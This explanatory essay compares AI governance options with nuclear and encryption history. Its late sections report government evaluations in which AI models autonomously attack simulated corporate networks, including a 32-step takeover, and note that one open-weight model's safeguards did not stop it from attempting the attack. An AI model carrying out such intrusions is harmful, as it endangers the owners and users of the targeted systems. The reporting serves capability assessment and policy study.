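# Who should control dangerous AI capabilities: governments, treaties or accountable private developers

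## Three answers to who should hold dangerous AI

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can now do things that governments treat as national security matters, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Private companies built these models and mostly decide who may use them. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether that should continue. Some want the state to hold these capabilities. Others want limits set by treaty, rules that keep a particular person responsible for what a machine does, or control by private developers who are accountable under the law.

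### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can do many kinds of task, from summarising text to writing computer code. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the model's small processing units when the model makes mistakes. Engineers call these strengths the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

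A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations try. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* cites an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that found at least seven Chinese developers with strong systems. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights, and anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. The leading American laboratories mostly keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's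 Open AI Models*, Chinese laboratories have become the default choice worldwide for developers who want a model they can download.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause mass harm or shift military power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covers deception, persuasion and political strategy as well as weapons and hacking, but most of the security debate is about three capabilities.

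The evidence is strongest for cyber attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that, in a competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and describe criminal and state-linked groups that already use AI in their operations. They leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more. Their evidence ends in December 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could identify and exploit software vulnerabilities. By June the press had reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

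Biological weapons are a less certain case. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. Failing to rule out this risk is weaker evidence than demonstrating it, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much the practical difficulties of obtaining and handling materials still hold people back.

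Automated AI research worries governments because a developer whose models can do much of the work of building better models could pull ahead of its rivals and regulators faster than they can react. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) lists progress towards this "recursive self-improvement" among the severe risks that federal law should address, alongside cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from the same month, says recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but concedes that nobody has a clear definition of it.

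### Access and control

State access is easy to confuse with state control. State access is a government's ability to test or use a model that someone else owns. State control is its power to decide who may build, release or use a model. An intelligence agency that subscribes to a company's model has access, but it cannot decide whether the company also sells the model to a bank or publishes the weights.

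Between an ordinary purchase and outright ownership there are several steps, here in rough order from the least state power to the most:

1. Buying under contract. The government uses a model on terms the supplier accepts. In July 2025, as Fried recounts, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to put a model on classified US networks, under an agreement that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.
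2. Testing before release. Officials examine a model before other customers get it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for a voluntary window of up to 30 days.
3. Blocking a release. Officials keep a model from its users or force its withdrawal. On June 12, 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company, unable to sort its users by nationality, switched both off for everyone.
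4. Compelling supply. Officials order a company to deliver a model or to serve the government first. The Cairo Review names the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, as a possible tool; the Biden administration used it in 2023 to demand information from developers, which is a much smaller thing.
5. Exclusive use. The state keeps a capability for itself and denies it to private parties, as the United States did with atomic weapons after 1945.
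6. Ownership. The state holds the company or its key assets. The US government's stake in the chip maker Intel is a partial example from a neighbouring industry.

Buying and testing give a government access. From blocking onwards it has control.

Fried describes the testing window as a requirement, but the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls the framework voluntary and gives officials no authority under that section to create a mandatory licence or clearance. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*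 (2026) warns that major developers may decline to take part, officials may define the covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

Access and control can be hard to separate in practice. The US Commerce Department lifted the June restrictions within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to let the government see future frontier models before their release. If that account is right, officials used their power to impose restrictions to obtain access, and companies that saw this happen may feel unable to refuse the next voluntary test.

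Contracts can also give the government considerable power over AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the executive order, requires national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which contains separate essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen, a former NSA official, divides the dispute behind the memorandum into who controls a system once it is in service and what that system may lawfully do. The requirement gives the government control over systems in service, but leaves open whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides which uses are lawful.

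A government also does not have to take these steps in order. A small nonvoting stake gives it less influence over a model than an order to withdraw the model would. The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will proceed through reporting duties, conditions on release and increasingly close military integration, a path some writers call soft nationalization. It expects Washington to reserve formal seizure for a crisis.

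### The existence argument and the replies to it

One case for state control is the existence argument. A dangerous capability will exist whatever any single company or government decides, because rivals are working towards it and nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. Since someone will hold the capability, it should be the state, which has the duty of defence and the means to keep secrets.

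Just Security, a law and policy journal, makes the point about published weights without drawing that conclusion, and the history of Claude Mythos Preview is a test of how soon rivals catch up. Even a reader who accepts the inevitability has reason to doubt the second sentence. If anyone can download the capability some months later, holding the first copy gives the state a head start but not a lasting monopoly. Some advocates of state ownership do not need the argument. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to the owners, because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction and does not want oligarchs to have it.

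The question of who should hold dangerous AI assumes that it will exist. International limits might prevent it, or delay it and keep it under supervision, if the states that matter agree to restrict the most dangerous development and can check on one another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one such scheme, based on nuclear controls. Each country would regulate large training projects according to the computing power they use, approving them in advance and requiring reports from data centres. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would certify the national systems, and states without certification could not import advanced chips. The plan therefore depends on chips remaining scarce and traceable enough for exporters to withhold them. It also includes joint frontier training by the United States and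 its allies, which would give that one project a great deal of capability.

China is another difficulty. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested a US-led body that could include China. The Cairo Review supports the idea but expects US-China talks to produce, at best, narrow understandings on catastrophic risks and on communication during incidents, while the AI race continues.

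A different answer is to accept that armed forces and agencies will have these systems and to make people responsible for their use. The main requirement is meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand, decide on and answer for a weapon's use of force. NSPM-11 applies a version of this to AI in general by keeping commanders and heads of agencies responsible for ensuring that its use respects the law and civil liberties. It also ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, considers human responsibility the right basis for governing military AI and notes that experts from both parties have long argued for it. But he cautions that the rule works only if the people who apply it respect the other institutions meant to check them, and he doubts that everyone trusts the present White House to do so.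 The key terms are also vague. Fried considers when a person is meaningfully "in the loop" to be a political and legal judgement that a technical standard cannot settle.

The third answer leaves the models with private developers but regulates them by law. Developers would have to disclose what their models can do, submit to outside audits and be held accountable for harm. OpenAI itself wrote in its blueprint that representative government should decide how to handle frontier risks, "not … private companies acting alone". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines the blueprint closely and discusses it alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

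The accord that the largest American developers have signed is weaker than a law. Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* reports that each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a later meeting with the White House, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026 and said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January 2027. Those are dates for starting to check, and the accord sets no detailed standard for what an auditor must test. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety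 legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, says that many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere, but that the companies also face cheaper open-weight competitors and have commercial reasons to favour some rules over others.

### Too much power in few hands

All these positions face the same worry, that a small group will end up with a capability nobody outside it can restrain, but people disagree about which group to fear.

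Some worry about companies holding this power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. It warns that such firms could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute. The US government has a similar problem, because a supplier that may suspend its service during a war has what Fried calls a "de facto veto" over state action. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV rejected the idea that technical power brings a right to govern.

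Others are more worried about government power. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the US executive can penalise an AI company without a specific statute, fixed thresholds or published reasons. Emil Michael, a White House official, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The think tank worries that a future administration could use the same powers against a model whose political tone it dislikes. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that public ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because a government with shares in a developer may be slower to investigate it, sue it or break it up.

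Foreign governments have reason to fear control by both the US government and private developers. When the two Anthropic models became unavailable in June 2026, a French government advisory council said the "kill switch" that Europeans had been warning about had arrived. A decision in Washington and a company's technical limits had removed a service that other countries relied on, and those countries had no part in either.

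### Questions to ask of each case

The disputes over dangerous capabilities, from atomic energy in 1945 to the AI models of 2026, involve different technologies and laws, but asking the same five questions about each makes them comparable.

- Who held the capability? The holder may be a developer, a government or anyone with a download link. For a closed model it may also be useful to ask who ran the computers, since cloud companies can raise an alarm or cut off service.
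- Who wanted it, or wanted to keep it from others? A military customer that seeks fewer restrictions and a regulator that seeks more may belong to the same government.
- By what legal instrument did they act? A contract, an export order, a statute and a treaty differ in how fast officials can use them and how easily a successor can undo them.
- Who could check the decision? Courts, legislatures, auditors and inspectors are the usual candidates, and secrecy can shut out any of them. Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11 both state that they create no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company with a grievance must find its footing in some other law.
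- What happened? An order on paper may have little effect, while a request without legal force may delay a release by weeks.

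## Atomic energy after 1945: state monopoly and a failed treaty

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. It then proposed handing the dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. Meanwhile, Congress made atomic energy a state monopoly, which it partly opened to private companies eight years later.

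American officials began from a version of the existence argument. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. Unlike today's advocates of state control, the three leaders concluded that control had to be international.

### An authority that would own the dangerous work

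In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out how international control might operate. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered the obvious plan, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it.

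Their main reason was that making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve most of the same steps. If every nation could carry out those steps, inspectors would have to judge intentions from activities that looked alike. One plant for separating the explosive form of uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check employees as well as instruments. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the engineers they watched, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job that was mostly policing. Suspicion would also give each country a motive to start a secret programme of its own.

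The consultants therefore proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the uranium mines, the refineries and the reactors that make plutonium. Nations and their citizens would lose the legal right to run them. An inspector would no longer have to prove what a mine was for, because any mine outside the Authority's control would itself be a violation. The Authority would also do research, including on explosives, so that its staff could recognise new methods of evasion. Countries would keep the safer activities, such as medical uses and power from "denatured" fuel, which scientists then wrongly believed they could make useless for bombs.

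All this depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Rich ore also seemed to exist in few places. The consultants wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document became known, leaves the order of the steps largely to negotiation. The Authority would take control of raw materials first. The United States would hand over its plants, stockpiles and the Los Alamos laboratory in later stages, and would release its secrets gradually. If the scheme collapsed halfway, the facilities would still be on American soil. Once it was complete, the Authority's plants would stand in several countries, so no government could seize all of them.

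### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute the choice largely to Baruch's standing with Congress and conservatives. Baruch kept the Authority but changed the consultants' plan in three ways.

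In his speech of June 14, 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch added a call for penalties, fixed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also wanted to bar the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect a violator, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

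He also proposed letting private companies continue to mine and refine uranium under the Authority's licence and inspection, whereas the consultants had wanted the Authority to do both itself.

The third change was to the order of steps. A survey of uranium resources would come first, so the Soviet Union would reveal its deposits early. The United States would stop making bombs only when the whole control system was working and the punishments were in place.

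Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, he wanted to consider enforcement only after the ban had taken effect. Each state would punish offenders under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would therefore have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether others were building them.

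On December 30, 1946, the commission adopted its report, based on the American plan, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, as Kihss (1946) reported for the New York Herald Tribune. The margin made no difference because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

### Why the talks failed

The quarrel over the veto drew the most attention. Time reported that delegates who had applauded Baruch's speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, all doubted that the veto mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and the other powers could go to war without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had talked up the issue so much that he could no longer compromise on it.

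The order of steps was a more serious obstacle. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both while the United States kept its bombs. The United States could take the survey results and then withdraw, having given up very little. Gromyko's sequence would have put the risk on the Americans instead.

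Better diplomacy could hardly have solved the problem underlying the argument about sequence. Inspection thorough enough to reassure American officials would have exposed more of the Soviet Union to foreigners than Stalin could accept. The same difficulty can arise with any technology if outsiders cannot detect its dangerous uses without also seeing much else.

Neither government wanted agreement badly enough to take such risks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, both were negotiating mainly for propaganda by the middle of 1946. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think a deal was possible or even desirable. Many American officials saw the bomb as the only way to defend Europe with a shrunken army.

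Many of them also expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart beside an American automobile and thought Soviet uranium was too poor to exploit quickly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. Stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

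### Public ownership at home

While Baruch negotiated, Congress was deciding who would run atomic energy in the United States. The army backed a bill that gave officers a large role, and many atomic scientists campaigned against it. They won, but Zaidi and Dafoe believe the campaign took time and effort the scientists might have spent on international control.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It gave the wartime plants and laboratories to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The government owned all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosion, and nearly all the facilities for producing it. Private contractors still ran many of the plants for the government, as they had during the war.

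The act also made secrecy the default. Its category of "restricted data" covered information about designing weapons, producing fissile material and using that material for power. Such information was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person was a private researcher with no government contract, and it stayed secret until the commission released it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the country could be sentenced to death. A joint committee of Congress supervised the commission, but outsiders had little information for judging either body.

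Secrecy had mixed results. Soviet spies had already taken information from Los Alamos. The US government had also published a semi-technical account of the project, the Smyth Report, days after the bombings, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Groves himself had supported publication, partly to mark what officials could discuss in public. The 1946 act tightened secrecy and cut off Britain, a partner in the wartime project, but Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Toby Ord's conclusion that a secret AI project with security as strict as Los Alamos's would still leak its key ideas, leaving rivals close behind.

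Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 because it wanted a nuclear power industry. A new Atomic Energy Act let companies build and own reactors under licence and gave them access to some restricted data. The government owned the fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, and weapons remained entirely under state control. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress ended that conflict of interest by giving regulation to a separate agency.

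Even with licences available, companies hesitated to build reactors, since one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this by dividing the loss between private insurers and the government. Operators of large reactors bought as much private insurance as they could, at first $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped liability for an accident at the total, $560 million. From 1975 Congress replaced most of the government's share with a pool to which every reactor operator must contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance. The combined cover is now about $16 billion.

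Supporters of the act could say that accident victims have a large fund to claim from, even if the company responsible fails. Critics call the cap a subsidy because victims bear any damage above it unless Congress pays, and because an operator that does not face the full loss has less reason to prevent it. But the pool helps safety by giving each company a financial interest in how carefully its competitors run their reactors. No accident has yet reached the cap. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

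### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors

International control came back in a weaker form. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to make weapons, a programme he called Atoms for Peace. It led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which audits nuclear material but does not own it. According to Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), uranium had by then proved more abundant than the planners of 1946 believed, so owning all the mines was no longer practical.

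The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned the exchange into a general bargain. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members gave up the right to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspection in return for the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

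IAEA inspectors check a country's accounts of its nuclear material against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had rejected a similar system as inadequate, and Iraq partly proved them right. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the agency checked the sites Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept it.

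Even so, far fewer countries have the bomb than people once feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine do now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few weapons and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet ones left on their territory.

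The treaty helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but so did American and Soviet pressure, military alliances and the cost of a weapons programme. Sharing peaceful nuclear technology also carried risks. Summerscales counts India and Pakistan, neither of which joined the treaty, among the countries that received such help and later built weapons. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. The rules also didn't stop countries that already had the bomb from building more, and the Cold War arms race produced well over 50,000 weapons.

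The evidence from atomic weapons is mixed for the existence argument, the claim that a dangerous technology "will exist anyway." The Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, quickly built a bomb, but most countries that could have built one never did, including Sweden and Brazil, which both explored the option.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but argues that comparing them can still help people avoid failed methods and find useful concepts. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, has applied the comparison to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. How well the comparison supports an argument depends on which feature of atomic energy the argument relies on.

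The 1946 plan relied on uranium being scarce. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips, which proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would ration. Chips limit who can train a frontier model, just as enrichment plants limit who can make weapons-grade uranium even now that ore is common. But a government can lock up and count its plutonium, whereas a finished model is a file, and a thief can copy its weights without removing the original. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) contrasts atomic bombs, which are expensive to build and hard to hide, with weaponised AI, which is likely to be neither. That description of AI fits running a published model better than training a new one at the frontier.

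AI also differs from nuclear technology in purpose, though less than it first appears. Nuclear technology had peaceful uses too, and the overlap between power and weapons was why simple inspection would not work. But the consultants could still draw up a short list of dangerous activities and leave the rest alone. The same general-purpose model may write one company's software and search for ways into another's. If officials take the model away, they remove both uses, and ordinary customers have far more to lose than they did in 1946, when no nuclear power industry existed.

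Another difference is that governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies have led the development of AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out. In 1946, Congress mainly had to decide which public body would control the technology the government already had. To create a similar monopoly in AI, it would have to seize or buy some of the most valuable companies in the world, whose products customers use every day. The 1954 act is not a precedent for this, because it moved nuclear technology from the state towards business.

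Verification is harder to judge. Summerscales describes how satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling eventually let countries monitor nuclear activity from a distance, without the intrusive visits that Moscow had refused. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. But a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that streams films or runs a bank's accounts. The consultants' ownership plan avoided this problem by making it an offence simply to possess the plant. A comparable rule for AI would ban or license large computing clusters whatever their owners said they were for.

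Zaidi and Dafoe add two differences that make agreement on AI less likely. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do, while the worst risks of AI remain partly theoretical. And once a country could strike back after any attack, it gained little from more warheads, but nobody has identified a comparable point beyond which more capable AI adds little. They also caution that the early atomic years are a single case, which historians know mostly from the American side. The details of the bargaining are therefore better evidence than the fact that it failed.

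### The encryption counterexample

Some writers see atomic energy as one case of a general law. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that governments have taken authority over every dual-use technology that substantially changed the power of states, and that AI will follow. His examples include space launch, telecommunications and cryptography, though cryptography is a poor example for his argument.

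Until the mid-1990s American export rules classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally sell abroad only versions with short keys, often of 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about a trillion, which an attacker with enough computers can try one by one. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found such a key in eight days using idle time on ordinary workstations. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities, far too many to search this way.

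The export rules did not keep strong encryption in the country. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages back into working software. The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls but left a copy of each key with the government. Hardly anyone bought it. Federal judges in California ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and American companies complained of losing sales to foreign competitors. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

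Grogan concedes that encryption spread "beyond regulatory reach". His claim is correct only because he limits it to "national security applications", where the NSA still decides which encryption may protect American secrets. But any government can set rules for its own equipment. The existence argument requires the state to control what others have as well, and the United States tried and failed to do that with encryption.

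Export controls on encryption failed partly because officials chose to give them up. Encryption mostly protects its users, and online commerce needed it, so officials had good reasons that would not apply to a tool for making weapons. One programmer could also write a strong encryption program at home, while few organisations can afford to develop a frontier model. AI training therefore has something like the bottleneck that made nuclear controls possible. Once a developer publishes the weights, however, an export rule is as hard to enforce as it was against Zimmermann's program. The time a government has to act depends on the open-weight lag, the interval between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in one that anybody can download.

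## Claude Mythos Preview: would the capability exist anyway?

Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for measuring that interval because its announcement date is known and testers have since put open-weight models through the same exercises. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic claimed that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws.

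Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. No regulator had required any of this, and as Just Security pointed out, no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model generally.

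Anthropic's announcement warned that capabilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview would soon spread beyond the company, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* quotes Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, telling the magazine WIRED to prepare for a world where such capabilities are "broadly available in 6, 12, 24 months".

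Anthropic had also been talking to US officials about the model's uses in attack and defence. If the NSA did use the company's best model on Chinese networks, as the press later reported, it did so as a customer, like JPMorganChase, and Anthropic still owned and controlled the model.

### Testing the claims

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body for AI models, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model started with access to the network and a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of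 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had not finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

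These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some security specialists thought the alarm was excessive. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes the head of security at Cisco, one of the launch partners, who mainly valued the model's speed in scanning code and its help in reducing false alarms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to answer the question from public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a flaw from working out how to exploit a known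 one, two skills that the announcement had put together.

To assess exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks and found that the version of Mythos Preview given to Anthropic's partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also funded extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Much of the capability to find flaws may therefore have existed before April 2026, but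 Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to exploit them.

### The existence argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument for state control runs as follows:

1. Rivals will build the capability whatever any one developer decides.
2. It will then spread, eventually to people who mean harm.
3. Private companies cannot keep it secure.
4. The state can.
5. So the state should hold it.

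There is strong evidence that rivals will build the same capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by July four publicly available closed models had finished "The Last Ones". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks such skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. A developer may therefore end up with a hacking tool without setting out to build one, and could avoid this only by giving up much of what customers pay for.

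If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, the trend would have reached the same level around November 2026 without it. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's earlier models helped set the trend, but it suggests that one company's restraint would have delayed the capability by months rather than years. The companies that caught up first were all American, so one government could have restricted all of them. The claim that the capability would exist anyway also assumes that rivals remain free to continue, and an agreement among states to slow development would change that.

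### When would anyone be able to download it?

Whether the capability spreads beyond a few companies depends mostly on open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that, on an index of general ability, these models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the hacking ability of two Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from February, but on the simulated networks it only matched a closed model from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on "The Last Ones". AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

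Other estimates are at the longer end of that range. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, suggested five to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch's cyber index and a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3. Adding each figure to April 2026 gives a predicted date for an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview.

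| Estimate | Lag | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months on average | August 2026 |
| AISI, cyber tests of two models | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Strait, in Figueiredo | 5 to 7 months | September to November 2026 |
| Barry, cyber index | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |

The calculation assumes that open models catch up after a sudden jump as quickly as they do during steady progress, and AISI warned that its figures were not a prediction of this. A more cautious calculation starts from the trend. If the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in November 2026, and open models lag the trend by 4 to 7 months, they would reach that level between March and June 2027.

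A partial equivalent came early, little more than three months after Anthropic's announcement. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with the weights due by July 27. AISI tested the model with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the task.

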